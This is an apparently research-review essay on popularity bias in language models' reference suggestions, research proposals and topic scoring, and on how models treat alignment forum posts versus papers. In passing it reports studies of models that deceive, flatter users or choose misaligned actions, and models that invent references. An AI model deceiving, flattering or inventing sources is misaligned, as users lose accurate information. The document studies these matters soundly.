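Published references show only what authors accepted, so they can hide a strong skew in what a model suggested. Suppose an author already has 30 references, 12 of them highly cited. A model suggests ten papers, eight of them highly cited. Seven of those eight are already on the list because the author knows the famous work. The author adds the other three suggestions, one highly cited and two obscure. The highly cited share of the list falls from 40% to 39% (13 of 33), even though 80% of the model's suggestions were highly cited.

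The model's suggestions were twice as skewed as the author's list, yet the list became slightly less skewed. For a newcomer who knew none of the eight, the same suggestions would have made the list more skewed. This might help explain why the average adopter's references changed little while less experienced authors tended to cite prominent names, but neither study recorded what the models suggested.

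Following the same author over time controls for stable differences between people, such as their native language or usual field, but not for changes that coincide with adopting a language model. An author may turn to a chatbot because they are starting a new topic or working with a new co-author, and either could change what they cite. Kusumegi and colleagues also note that they can't tell which co-author used a model, and that their detector almost certainly misses authors who heavily edit the model's text.

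Researchers could separate the tool's effect from the authors' choices by giving a random half of a group of authors access to a literature tool, recording every suggestion, and comparing the reference lists in the finished papers. The records would show whether the tool suggested famous papers and, if it did, whether authors discarded them or already had them.

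## Which topics and ideas models propose

Models favour highly cited papers when they write reference lists from memory, but this doesn't show that they steer researchers towards crowded topics. A model can cite famous papers and still propose an unusual project. For example, a plan to date medieval manuscripts from their handwriting might cite the best-known paper on image recognition. A model could also propose a project on a crowded topic, such as a new chatbot benchmark, and cite little-known papers.

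A direct test would be to ask a model for research proposals in a field without telling it which topics to choose, sort the proposals by topic, and compare each topic's share of the proposals with its share of the literature.

| Topic | Share of the literature | Share of the proposals | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 66% | 1.32 |
| B | 30% | 24% | 0.80 |
| C | 20% | 10% | 0.50 |

This model amplifies the existing skew towards the largest topic, but the result depends on which years of papers its proposals are compared with. If topic C makes up 10% of the model's proposals, 20% of all papers and only 5% of last year's, the model underrepresents C by half relative to all papers but proposes it at twice its current share.

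Nobody seems to have published exactly this comparison for language models, in alignment or any other field. Several studies measure related things, such as how varied models' proposals are or which topics a model rates highly.

### Proposals compared with the following year's papers

Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, came closest to a direct test. For each of four research areas, they gave six models the literature up to the end of 2025 and asked for research proposals. They compared more than 90,000 proposals with the papers that people published in the same area between January and August 2026. The areas were machine learning systems, code generation, world models (models that predict how an environment will change) and automated research.

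A language model summarised every proposal and paper under five headings: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. A model judge then checked which headings agreed between similar documents, giving more weight to rare kinds of agreement. Zhong and colleagues compared the human papers with one another and found scores for matching ideas of 10.5% to 13.9%, depending on the area. The models' scores averaged 18% of that human level, or roughly 2%.

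The models often took up the same tasks and general methods as the human researchers but rarely proposed the same concrete approaches, so the low score doesn't mean that they chose unpopular topics. The researchers could also respond to events in 2026 that the models' literature didn't cover. This advantage probably doesn't explain the whole shortfall, because newer models, which may have seen some of the 2026 papers in training, matched fewer ideas than older ones.

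The results on variety are more informative about concentration. In one condition, Zhong and colleagues gave the models only the definition of the area. In another, they assigned each proposal a topic and let the models consult earlier proposals. The table shows idea diversity for machine learning systems. A low score means that proposals share much of their content with similar proposals.

| Source | Free choice of topic | Assigned topics |
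|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 17% | 53% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 35% | 72% |
| Human papers | 85% | |

When left to choose, both models repeatedly proposed similar ideas. The scores suggest that if a hundred newcomers asked one of these models for a project, many of the proposals would be near-duplicates, but they don't measure whether the ideas were on popular topics.

Zhong and colleagues also tried giving the models a list of the area's most common tasks and methods, with each one's share of recent papers. Gemini's idea diversity fell slightly, from 17% to 15%, even though it could have used the list to avoid crowded topics. Assigning topics worked much better, but the researchers assigned them roughly in proportion to how common they were in the literature. This makes the proposals more varied without giving rare topics more than their existing share.

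More unusual proposals would not necessarily be better. When experts reviewed proposals without knowing who wrote them, they gave the worst ratings to those whose ideas no 2026 paper shared. Zhong and colleagues conclude that these ideas were weaker, not overlooked opportunities. This conclusion is probably right on average, though reviewers from the same community may also undervalue unfashionable work.

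### Bridging and synthesis

Models also favour certain types of idea. Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, started from 11,683 papers, about half from machine learning conferences and half from *Nature Communications*. For each paper, a language model extracted the main idea and picked out a few earlier papers that probably led to it. Nine models then read the titles and abstracts of those earlier papers and proposed one new idea each, giving about 105,000 model ideas.

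Each idea received one main label for its motivation and one for its method, each chosen from seven options. An idea might respond to a contradiction, a missing explanation, assumptions that are too narrow, missing evidence, disconnected lines of work, a risk of failure or a lack of resources. Its method might combine existing work, extend its scope, make it more robust, derive something formally, measure something, build something or optimise something.

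Models were far more likely than human authors to propose linking disconnected lines of work and to use synthesis (combining or unifying existing work) as the main method.

| Type of idea | Human papers | Nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge, all papers | 12.1% | 47.1–64.2% |
| Bridge, machine learning | 14.0% | 58.7–82.3% |
| Bridge, *Nature Communications* | 10.2% | 24.3–54.2% |
| Synthesis, all papers | 5.1% | 22.5–38.7% |
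| Synthesis, machine learning | 6.6% | 35.5–59.9% |
| Synthesis, *Nature Communications* | 3.4% | 8.8–19.5% |

GPT-5.4-mini assigned the labels, although it was also one of the nine models being tested. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 150 and largely agreed with its labels.

The task may have encouraged bridging. The prompt described the model as skilled at "synthesizing ideas" and asked it to find gaps across several papers. When Chen, Zhao and Cohan tried more neutral wording, the number of bridging ideas fell from 5,807 to 5,247 for Qwen3-8B but rose from 6,094 to 6,368 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so the original wording wasn't the main cause. But the neutral prompt still supplied a handful of papers and asked for one coherent idea based only on them, and connecting the papers is an obvious way to answer. A researcher can also draw on failed experiments, conversations and other reading.

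Replacing the abstracts with summaries of the full papers worsened the tendency to propose bridging ideas in both models. Extended reasoning also worsened it in Qwen3-8B, raising the share of bridging ideas from 49.7% to 71.1%.

The text of an idea that really combines several papers should be about equally similar to each of them. Using embeddings, Chen, Zhao and Cohan found that the human ideas were more evenly similar to the earlier papers than the ideas from Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash were. These models may present an idea as combining several papers even when it mostly extends one, which doesn't fit easily with the claim that models combine more sources than people do.

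### First drafts and survivors

In a published comment, *Survivorship Bias in Published-Paper Baselines for Research-Idea Distributions*, Dahl (2026) objects that the human ideas have been through a long selection process, while the model ideas are first drafts. Researchers abandon many ideas after talking to colleagues or running a failed pilot, and funders and reviewers reject others. People may come up with many bridging ideas but publish few, because such ideas are easy to think of and the weak ones are easy to reject.

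If bridging ideas were as common in human first drafts as in the models' proposals, selection could explain the published figures only if other ideas were about 6 to 13 times as likely to reach publication. For example, suppose researchers have 1,000 first ideas, half of them bridging. If they publish 50 of the 500 other ideas and 7 of the 500 bridging ones, bridging ideas make up 7 of 57 published ideas, or 12%, as in the real data.

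That is a strong filter, and Dahl doesn't estimate the real survival rates. A weaker filter would still explain part of the gap. If other ideas were three times as likely as bridges to survive, about 29% of human first drafts would be bridges, which is more than twice the published share but well below the models' 47% to 64%.

Giving human researchers the same sets of earlier papers and asking for their first ideas would answer the objection. If those ideas are also mostly bridges, the gap reflects what gets published more than how language models generate ideas. Dahl also suggests sampling rejected submissions, abandoned drafts and unfunded proposals.

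*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025) may already provide some suitable human ideas. In the study, 43 researchers carried out randomly assigned ideas from either human experts or a language model. The experts' ideas had not been peer reviewed, so they were much closer to first drafts than published papers are. After the experiments, reviewers' scores fell significantly more for the model's ideas than for the experts'. The study compared the quality of the ideas and not their types, but someone could apply the same labels to them and count how many of the experts' ideas were bridges.

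### Why a type of idea is not a topic

Even if Dahl's objection is wrong, a preference for bridging would differ from a preference for popular topics. A model could propose a bridge between two subjects that almost nobody studies, or a new measurement, which counts as a different type of idea, on the most studied topic in the field.

Chen, Zhao and Cohan deliberately kept topic out of their comparison. The earlier papers largely determined the subject of each idea, and the labelling instructions ruled out classifying by topic. This made the comparison of types fairer, but it means the main results can't show which topics a model would choose for itself.

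Their analysis of technical concepts comes a little closer. They pooled the human ideas with those of two models, so about 67% of the mentions of any concept would come from models if humans and models used it at the same rate. The models' share was 95% for multi-omics integration (combining several kinds of biological data), 93% for diffusion policy (a method of controlling robots) and 90% for in-context learning. Human authors relatively often used concepts such as molecular interactions and tracking trajectories.

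Chen, Zhao and Cohan describe the concepts that appeared most in the models' ideas as common technical themes. The people and the models started from the same earlier papers, so this may be a sign that models drift towards fashionable concepts. But the researchers counted only how often a concept appeared in the ideas, and a direct test would also need to measure how common it was in the literature.

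### Scoring research on different topics

A model's preference for certain topics can also affect how it judges ideas, for example when a researcher asks which of three projects is the most promising. *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?* (Thelwall, 2026) used two open-weight models, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemma 3 27B, to score the quality of 73,489 articles from 15 health and life science journals. Thelwall ran each prompt five times, averaged the scores, and looked for words more common in the titles and abstracts of higher-scoring articles.

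GPT-OSS-120B favoured research on viruses, genes and cells over research with surveys, patients or students. The word "virus" appeared in 8.7% of the articles in the higher-scoring half and 3.2% of those in the lower-scoring half, while "questionnaire" appeared in 1.8% and 5.3%, respectively. Many such differences also appeared within single journals, so they aren't only due to some journals publishing better work.

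These preferences don't follow popularity in any simple way. When Thelwall grouped the articles by subject, studies of viruses had the highest average score, but articles about Covid-19 and health had the lowest. The articles dated from 2020 to 2023, when many researchers were studying Covid-19.

Gemma 3 27B and GPT-OSS-120B had broadly similar preferences, but Gemma gave relatively higher scores to machine learning research and GPT-OSS to virus research. Thelwall concludes that at least one of the models is biased, because if each article has a correct score, the two sets of scores can't both be right about how these topics compare.

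GPT-OSS-120B also spread its scores more widely, which could make the disagreement look larger. Its average scores for titles and abstracts differed by 0.48 points between the lowest- and highest-scoring journals, compared with 0.38 for Gemma. A wider spread pushes high-scoring topics up and low-scoring ones down, even if both models rank the topics identically. This should have lowered GPT-OSS-120B's scores most clearly for questionnaire research, which both models rated low, but the words that best distinguished the articles Gemma scored relatively higher were mostly about machine learning.

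The disagreement can't show which model is biased, or whether the bias favours popular topics. If the correct gap between a virus study and a machine learning study is 0.2 points, one model might give 0.2 and the other 0.1, or they might give 0.3 and 0.1 and both be wrong. Only expert scores for the same articles could settle this, and Thelwall had none. Even if the models had agreed, they could have shared the same bias.

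The scores are also for finished articles, so they don't show what either model would suggest to someone looking for a project. Thelwall adds that larger models seem to differ less from one another, so disagreements between frontier models may be smaller.

### Choosing between ideas

Whether a famous name sways a model's judgement of an idea seems to depend on the model's training. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, built a system that reads two research ideas and predicts which will do better on a set of benchmarks. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs of ideas with known results and gave it a tool for finding papers. The system picked the better-performing idea in 77% of 1,585 new pairs, while models without this training did about as well as guessing.

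They then added the names of ten famous labs, such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to the description of the losing idea in each pair. If the system had relied on reputation, its accuracy should have dropped sharply, but it did not.

This result is encouraging, but it applies only partly to ordinary research advice. The system learned which features predict success from thousands of examples with known outcomes, and a general chatbot hasn't had that training. A list of ten laboratories at the end of a description is also an odd cue, because it doesn't look like the authorship of a real paper. Jinadu and colleagues used realistic metadata and models with no special training, and swapping the metadata clearly affected which papers the models recommended. Doing well on a benchmark is also a much narrower goal than choosing a problem worth years of work.

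Wen and colleagues also report that untrained GPT-4.1 tended to favour older ideas when it received only the abstracts of related papers. Summaries of the whole papers reduced this tendency, and accuracy on 600 pairs of ideas rose from 38.8% to 53.0%. (Accuracy can fall below 50% because the researchers counted a prediction as wrong if it changed with the order of the ideas.) A research assistant that reads only abstracts might therefore favour established approaches because it lacks detail about newer ones.

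Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, tested a simpler choice with factual multiple-choice questions. They measured each answer's popularity by its Wikipedia page views. They report that in the hardest setting, where all three wrong answers were more popular than the correct one, models chose popular wrong answers 66% of the time.

That figure comes from one model, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, on one set of questions, and it is hard to interpret. The paper defines it as the share of choices that fell in the more popular half of the options, which are always wrong in this setting. This share and the share of correct answers should therefore add up to at most 100%, but for Claude 4.5 Sonnet they were 50.5% and 58.7%.

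Accuracy gives a clearer picture. The comparison is between wrong answers picked at random and wrong answers picked for being popular.

| Model | Accuracy, random wrong answers | Accuracy, popular wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 31.2% | 31.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 44.9% | 45.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 29.3% | 33.6% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 65.1% | 58.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.8% | 55.4% |

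Popular wrong answers seem to have misled the two frontier models in about 6 or 7 of every 100 questions, but they didn't reduce the small models' accuracy much, if at all. Abdallah and colleagues conclude that the bias is weaker in frontier models. They base this on the correlation between being correct and choosing a popular option, which is bound to be negative when every wrong option is more popular than the right one.

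The study is most relevant to research questions that have a right answer. If a researcher asks which of four statistical methods suits some data, a model might name a famous method that doesn't fit. Choosing between two good projects has no right answer, so favouring the better-known one isn't an error in the same sense.

*Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (Blumer, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studied choices without a right answer, including choices between baby names. In 65% to 75% of comparisons, five models preferred the name that was more popular for babies born in 2020. They had no clear preference for names more common in the population as a whole, and they tended to avoid names popular in 1960. Small changes in the wording of the question also affected the strength of some preferences.

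The distinction between current fashion and overall frequency would also matter for research topics, although they are very different from baby names. A model might propose a fast-growing topic more often than a larger, older one. Comparing its proposals only with the whole literature could then make it seem to avoid popular topics.

### Automated alignment researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study from Anthropic, offers some evidence on variety in alignment research. Its AI agents, built from Claude Opus 4.8, proposed and tested ways of training a small model to behave better. Each run tackled one of ten failures, such as deception or sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief). Five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours and could see one another's methods and scores.

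The researchers did measure how varied the methods were. For each failure, an agent reviewed the literature and drew up a list of common families of methods, and the researchers assigned every proposed method to a family. They then calculated the Shannon entropy, a measure of how evenly the proposals spread across the families:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of proposals in family i. The entropy is 0 if all the proposals fall into one family and 2 bits if they are spread evenly over four.

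Variety declined only slightly over the runs, while the agents' scores kept improving. Such a decline is unsurprising when agents can see which methods have scored well and have a reason to build on them. Across the ten failures, agents that explored more widely didn't get better results.

However, entropy doesn't measure popularity. Proposals split evenly among four families have an entropy of 2 bits whether those families account for nearly all of the human literature or hardly any of it. Detecting popularity bias would also require counting how many published papers belong to each family. The families came from a review of existing work, so a new kind of method might not have fit any of them.

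Chen, Wen and Kirchner also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced human researchers and started a separate run from each. These runs did no better than runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The agents' best methods also beat the best human idea on all seven failures for which people had submitted ideas. That comparison favours the agents, because each of their best methods was the top result of about 150 attempts, while the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score.

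People had chosen the failures and benchmarks in advance, so the agents chose only how to solve each problem. A narrow range of methods may do little harm when a benchmark can show which one works, but a narrow range of problems could matter much more when nobody yet knows which alignment problems are important. To test how models choose problems, researchers would have to let them pick their own, then sort the proposals by research agenda and compare them with a count of existing alignment work.

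## Alignment research published on forums and blogs

Existing alignment work is hard to count because much of it never goes through a journal or conference. Researchers who study how to make AI systems behave as people intend often publish on the Alignment Forum, a curated site for the field, or on LessWrong, a larger discussion site that also covers rationality and philosophy. AI companies post results on their own blogs. The main experiments on reference lists used databases of academic papers to check which references were real, so they provide little evidence about how models treat this informal literature.

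### Where the work appears

For *Researching Alignment Research* (2022), Kirchner, Smith and colleagues collected 2,138 Alignment Forum posts, 707 arXiv papers, 1,326 blog articles and 372 reports. That is about three forum posts for every arXiv paper. This is the most useful count, though it is now four years old.

That ratio overstates the forum's share. The team had chosen arXiv papers conservatively, starting from a bibliography compiled in early 2020, and their data seemed to show arXiv output falling. In a forum summary of the project, *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI alignment research*, they explain that they doubted this and trained a classifier to recognise alignment papers. It found many papers they had missed in arXiv's AI category, and with these included, the data showed rapid growth instead of a decline.

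They also grouped the posts and papers into five clusters by the similarity of their titles and abstracts. One cluster, which they called "alignment foundations", covers attempts to establish the field's basic concepts. Most of this work appeared on the Alignment Forum, while applied work appeared more often on arXiv. By their account, the foundations cluster contained most of the field's seminal work but had few connections to applied research. A model that omitted forum posts would therefore leave out mostly theory.

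Another post, *Unintentional AI safety research*, mentions a 2022 survey in which about half of respondents called the Alignment Forum their primary platform for sharing research. The result depends heavily on whom the survey reached. The post also suggests that relying on one forum may make researchers think alike. Forum readers vote on posts, and the resulting score, called karma, also measures popularity, so informal writing has its own famous and neglected work.

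Newer collections are much larger, but they contain different kinds of material. *lesswrong 260509*, a crawl of LessWrong, contains 45,933 posts and 906,338 comments on every subject the site covers. The database described in *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* has nearly 4,000 papers. Its creator started with about 350 papers and gathered roughly 8,000 others that cited at least three of them. Claude then read the roughly 3,000 of these that it confidently classified as AI safety.

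An uncited paper can enter this database only if it cites the right work. The creator acknowledges that the method underrepresents blog posts, which often lack a reference list that a citation database can read. The collections suggest that there are now far more alignment papers than Kirchner and colleagues found, but they don't show how the ratio of papers to posts has changed.

Some work appears both as a paper and as a blog post. Chen and colleagues' study of automated alignment researchers is on arXiv and on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, so anyone comparing papers with posts has to decide how to count it.

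### An idea that moved from a blog to a paper

In a 2025 blog post, the alignment researcher Alex Turner described "self-fulfilling misalignment", the possibility that models behave badly partly because their training data contain so many descriptions of AI systems behaving badly. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues credit him with the term and test the idea by training models from scratch on different data.

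Each model chose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of scenarios. On questions drawn from articles about AI safety, the model trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Removing most discussion of AI from the training text reduced this to 31%. Adding synthetic documents about misaligned AI raised it to 51%, and adding documents about well-behaved AI lowered it to 9%.

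The results support the general idea that such text matters, but the extra documents about misaligned AI made no difference on questions drawn from textbooks. And after further training to make the models helpful and safe, the model trained on those documents chose misaligned actions less often than the ordinary one.

For most readers, the paper is therefore a better recommendation than the post, because it has evidence that the post lacked and names the person who had the idea. Recommending papers over posts may be good model behavior whenever a post has been developed into a paper like this.

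Many posts will never become conference papers. Each of the models took about 20,000 hours of computing on an H100, a high-end AI chip, which few people who write on forums could afford. A conceptual argument may also have no obvious experiment to test it. If language models recommend only papers, they will leave out ideas that nobody had the money or a way to test.

Informal writing can also influence research even when it has no citation count. Tice and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5 to write their test questions from blog posts, podcast transcripts and textbook chapters. One question came from a passage in *AI 2027*, an online scenario about how AI might develop.

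### Text in web crawls

A model's ability to recommend a post depends on three kinds of visibility, which don't always go together.

| Kind of visibility | What it requires | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Text in web crawls | A crawler saves the page, and the developer's filters keep it | What a model can recall without searching |
| Record in a scholarly index | The index accepts posts, or someone uploads a paper version | Citation counts, and whether a study counts the reference as real |
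| Reach by search tools | The tool's index includes the page and ranks it high enough | What a model can find when it searches |

A LessWrong post may appear in every large web crawl but in no scholarly index, while the full text of a paywalled paper may be missing from the crawls even though the indexes have a perfect record of it.

People sometimes claim that alignment writing is scarce in training data. A commenter on Demski's *LLMs for alignment research* (2024) said this was why models were of little use to alignment experts. Demski had found that models helped with programming but not with the mathematical and philosophical side of alignment. When he asked for papers on very niche topics, they usually made up the references.

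He made clear that these were impressions, and they were mostly of Claude models older than Claude 3. They also don't identify the cause, since a model may have been trained on plenty of alignment theory and still reason badly about it. *Preparing for AI-assisted alignment research* takes a nearly opposite view of the data, arguing that public documents about alignment are plentiful but records of how researchers work step by step are missing.

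Measuring how much text from the two forums is in open training corpora would help to settle this. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) offers software that counts documents by web domain in corpora such as C4, a filtered web crawl. *Practical Datasets for Analyzing LLM Corpora Derived from Common Crawl* (Hagar and Bandy) provides domain statistics for 96 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and data on the pages in three training corpora. But there seem to be no published counts for LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, either in C4 or in newer corpora such as Dolma.

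A count from Common Crawl alone would not be enough, because developers train on filtered versions of it (Mozilla Foundation, 2024). The problem with C4 is that it comes from a 2019 crawl, which predates most of the posts.

Volunteers maintain the Alignment Research Dataset, which grew out of Kirchner and colleagues' project. Its description on the data-sharing site Hugging Face lists 14,271 documents totaling about 470 megabytes. At four bytes per token, a rough estimate is nearly 120 million tokens. If a training corpus of 500 billion tokens contained each document once, they would make up about 0.02% of it.

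The alignment collection would be a tiny part of a model's training data but a lot of text about one subject. The programmer Simon Willison found that his blog accounted for 189,767 tokens of C4, or 0.0001%. The alignment collection is about 600 times as large as his blog's share, although it includes many arXiv papers as well as posts.

How often other documents mention a post matters more than the total amount of forum and blog writing in the training data. If repetition explains which papers models recall, it should also explain which posts they recall. A model may easily name a post that hundreds of others discuss by title but fail to name one that received three comments, even if both are in the training data. This would be popularity bias within the informal literature, and comparing posts with papers would not reveal it.

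Tice and colleagues' filter flagged 9.3% of their main training data. It targeted discussion of AI in general and negative portrayals of intelligent non-human characters, so it would have flagged news stories and science fiction as well as alignment writing. The 9.3% figure is therefore not an estimate of how much of the data was alignment writing.

### References missing from scholarly databases

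*SafeEvo* (2026), a paper on how safety training works inside language models, cites a September 2024 Alignment Forum post called "Base LLMs refuse too", which was not published in a journal or at a conference. If a model had suggested the post in one of Algaba and colleagues' experiments, they might have found no match in Semantic Scholar or SciSciNet and wrongly counted it as nonexistent. A few posts would pass this check because some databases create records for web pages that papers cite.

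Suppose a model recommends six papers and four forum posts, all real and all relevant. If none of the posts has a record, the model's existence rate is 60%, and its median citation count comes from the six papers alone. A second model that recommends ten real papers has an existence rate of 100% and looks more reliable, even though the first may be more useful to someone working on alignment theory.

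Posts that human authors cited can also drop out of the ground truth references for the same reason. A model could then replace every post with a famous paper, and the comparison would not show the loss.

Zhao and colleagues removed references to non-academic sources before looking for invented ones, which was sensible because real web pages would otherwise have inflated the number of unmatched references. As a result, their study can't show whether authors who use language models cite fewer forum and blog posts. The removed references could help answer that question if someone counted the links to LessWrong and the Alignment Forum in alignment papers from before and after 2023, ideally following the same authors.

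Citation counts can be misleading even for informal work that has a scholarly record. In the comments on the Claude-built database, a reader asked about papers from the Transformer Circuits Thread, a website where a well-known group publishes research on the inner workings of models. Most were already in the database, but the reader, a former member of the group, had missed them because their arXiv versions had almost no citations. Researchers presumably cite the web versions instead, so ranking by arXiv citations would make well-known work look obscure.

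Researchers who survey the field can reproduce this gap by selecting papers by citation count. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) analysed influential papers to describe the dominant view of value in AI research. It started with four "seed papers", chosen by expert judgement and for having more than 1,000 citations on Google Scholar. All four concern training models to be helpful or to act on human preferences. The citation threshold suits a study of influential papers, but a forum post would rarely meet it, so the result doesn't describe alignment research as a whole.

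We can only infer how a model would treat a post when it can see the metadata. A post by a pseudonymous author would get close to zero on Jinadu and colleagues' authority score, since it has no venue, citations or h-index. Publishing the same text at a top conference would add about 0.35 on a scale that runs to 1.

Models might still choose the post despite a low score, because the score predicted their choices only slightly better than chance even for papers. A model might also treat missing details as unknown instead of bad, or recognise an author who is famous in alignment but has few academic publications. That experiment's questions on "LLM Alignment" don't show how models treat posts, since the candidates were all papers.

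### Search tools built on alignment writing

Some tools search alignment writing directly instead of using scholarly indexes. *AI Safety Chatbot* describes one from AISafety.info, a volunteer project that answers questions about AI risk. Its software splits the documents in the Alignment Research Dataset into short passages and stores an embedding of each. When a user asks a question, the software retrieves the passages closest in meaning and gives them to a language model, which writes an answer with links to the sources.

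The ranking doesn't use citation counts, so a passage from an obscure post can come ahead of one from a famous paper. But popularity still affects which posts the tool can return. According to a comment on Demski's post, it includes posts from LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and the Effective Altruism Forum only if they have a minimum karma. The minimum is a reasonable way to remove poor posts, but it also removes good ones that few people noticed.

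The dataset is also out of date. As of August 2024, the volunteers, who use the name StampyAI on Hugging Face, had not uploaded any files to their *alignment-research-dataset* there for nine months. More recently, its maintainer said in the discussion of the Claude-built database that the Hugging Face copy was out of date and that he was the main bottleneck. The chatbot's developers describe automatic updates, and their copy may be newer, but at least one user complained that the bot lacked information about some current sites.

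The developers call the chatbot a very early prototype. They planned to add thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons to compare prompts, but they give no figures for its accuracy or how well it finds relevant posts. No later evaluation seems to be available.

A general-purpose model with web search can read forum posts without this dataset, because they are free online. Espín-Noboa and Méndez suggest that web search favours scientists who are easy to find online. The same tendency might favour alignment forum posts, which are often easier to open than journal articles, and it would probably favour popular posts most.

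Search results matter even more when AI agents do the reading. In Chen and colleagues' system, four "librarian" agents survey earlier methods before the work begins, and all five research agents then read that survey. If the librarians miss a forum post, the research agents won't learn about it from the survey.

### An audit of alignment recommendations

No published audit seems to have measured which alignment work models recommend, or whether they favour papers over posts of similar quality, though such an experiment would not be very difficult to run.

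The sample could be 200 pairs, each a forum post and a paper that address the same narrow question and appeared within six months of each other. Alignment researchers would rate both for quality and relevance, using plain-text copies that don't show where each was published, and discard pairs in which one is clearly better. Work that exists as both a post and a paper would go in a separate group.

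Matching posts with papers excludes questions that only forum posts address. The audit should therefore include another 100 posts with no matching paper, and test whether models name these posts when asked questions that the posts answer directly.

Each model would do three tasks for every pair:

- Recommend ten things to read on the question, without web search.
- Do the same with web search.
- Choose between summaries of the post and the paper, written by the researchers in the same style and at the same length.

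In the third task, the prompt would call one summary a forum post and the other a conference paper. Half of the runs would use the true labels and half would swap them. If, in 60% of runs, the model picks the summary labeled as a conference paper, the label is affecting its choice, because each summary appears equally often under both labels.

Experimenters should run every prompt several times, with the summaries in random order, so that ordinary variation in the answers isn't mistaken for bias. People would search the open web for each suggestion from the first two tasks and record it as real, garbled or invented. They would also note each post's karma and each paper's citations, to see whether models mostly recall the famous ones. Alignment researchers could answer the same questions as a human baseline. They should include some who publish mainly on forums and some who publish mainly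 at conferences, since each group may favour its own literature.

More pairs would let the audit detect a smaller bias. The table shows how far from 50% the paper label's share of choices would have to be for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result at the 5% level. The calculation uses a standard deviation of 30 percentage points between pairs in the probability of choosing the paper label.

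| Pairs | One run each | Five runs each |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 points | 14 points |
| 200 | 10 points | 7 points |
| 400 | 7 points | 5 points |

With 200 pairs and five runs, the audit would probably detect a model that chose the paper label 57% of the time. Adding pairs helps more than adding runs, because repeating a prompt reduces the noise in one pair's result but not the differences between pairs.

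For the first task, suppose a model names the paper for 20% of the questions and the matching post for 10%. If the two outcomes are independent, 200 pairs with one run each would be just enough to detect the difference. A difference may be hard to detect if models rarely name either one, as is likely for narrow questions. The audit might then need broader questions or longer lists.

The results of the three tasks would also suggest different remedies. If models rarely name posts from memory but find them with web search, users can turn on search. If search doesn't find them either, the posts may need better indexing or a paper version. If models are given both summaries and still prefer whichever one the prompt calls a paper, hiding the label would help.

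## What the bias means for minority research agendas

A minority research agenda is a line of research with few researchers and publications relative to its field. Without an audit of which agendas language models recommend, any estimate of the harm to minority agendas depends on assumptions. Their size is a little easier to establish.

### How small the small agendas are

The latest field survey, Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), covers the year to November 2025 and sorts about 800 links into research agendas. Three of the smaller agendas are theoretical:

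- Agent foundations tries to define concepts such as agency and optimisation precisely enough to reason about AI far more capable than people. The survey names eight people and lists ten outputs, but doesn't estimate the total workforce.
- Natural abstractions studies how a system learns its concepts and whether they can translate into another system's concepts. It has between one and ten full-time workers and ten listed outputs.
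- The learning-theoretic agenda seeks a mathematical theory of agents, including what it means for two of them to be aligned. It has three full-time workers and six listed outputs.

Iterative alignment, the ordinary work of training models to produce better outputs, is at the other extreme. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 people work on it, which is more than 100 times as many as work on the learning-theoretic agenda. It has only three times as many listed outputs (18 against six), probably because company teams publish little of their work. A model that recommended iterative alignment three times as often as the learning-theoretic agenda would match the ratio of listed outputs, but it would recommend the learning-theoretic agenda far more often per person working on it.

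The survey lists about 770 outputs outside its sections on individual companies. Agent foundations accounts for 1.3% of them and the learning-theoretic agenda for 0.8%. These shares are rough, because the lists are selective and some outputs appear twice. The compilers spent only about two hours on each entry and admit that they mostly captured "legible work on legible problems", so they probably missed more early-stage theory than applied work.

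### A worked example with four agendas

Imagine a field in which four agendas hold 60%, 30%, 8% and 2% of the literature. A simple way to represent a model's skew is to raise each share to a power a and rescale the results so that they add up to 100%:

recommended share of agenda i = sᵢᵃ / Σ sⱼᵃ

With a = 1, the model recommends each agenda in proportion to the size of its literature, so the smallest agenda gets 2% of recommendations. With a = 1.5, that agenda's weight is 0.02^1.5 = 0.0028 and the four weights add up to 0.6545, so its share falls to 0.0028/0.6545, or about 0.4%.

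The chance that an agenda with recommended share r appears at least once in ten independent suggestions is 1 − (1 − r)¹⁰.

| Share of the literature | Share of recommendations, a = 1 | Share of recommendations, a = 1.5 | Chance of appearing in ten, a = 1 | Chance of appearing in ten, a = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 71.0% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 30% | 30% | 25.1% | 97% | 94% |
| 8% | 8% | 3.5% | 57% | 30% |
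| 2% | 2% | 0.4% | 18% | 4% |

The skew barely affects whether people hear about the two large agendas, but it makes the smallest one about four times less likely to come up. Without the skew, a user would need about 35 suggestions to have an even chance of seeing the smallest agenda at least once, compared with about 160 with it.

The exponent of 1.5 is an assumption chosen to show the effect of a moderate skew. No experiment has estimated it for research agendas, and the citation gap in reference lists is a different quantity. The result is sensitive to the exponent. At 1.2 the smallest agenda would get 1.1% of recommendations, and at 0.8 it would get 3.6%, more than its share of the literature.

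The table also assumes that the model's answers are independent of each other. If the model gives every user the same answer, it will mention the smallest agenda to everyone or to no one, however many people ask. But a user who asks for a list of ten different agendas should be more likely to see the smallest one than the table suggests, because the model can't fill the list by repeating a popular agenda.

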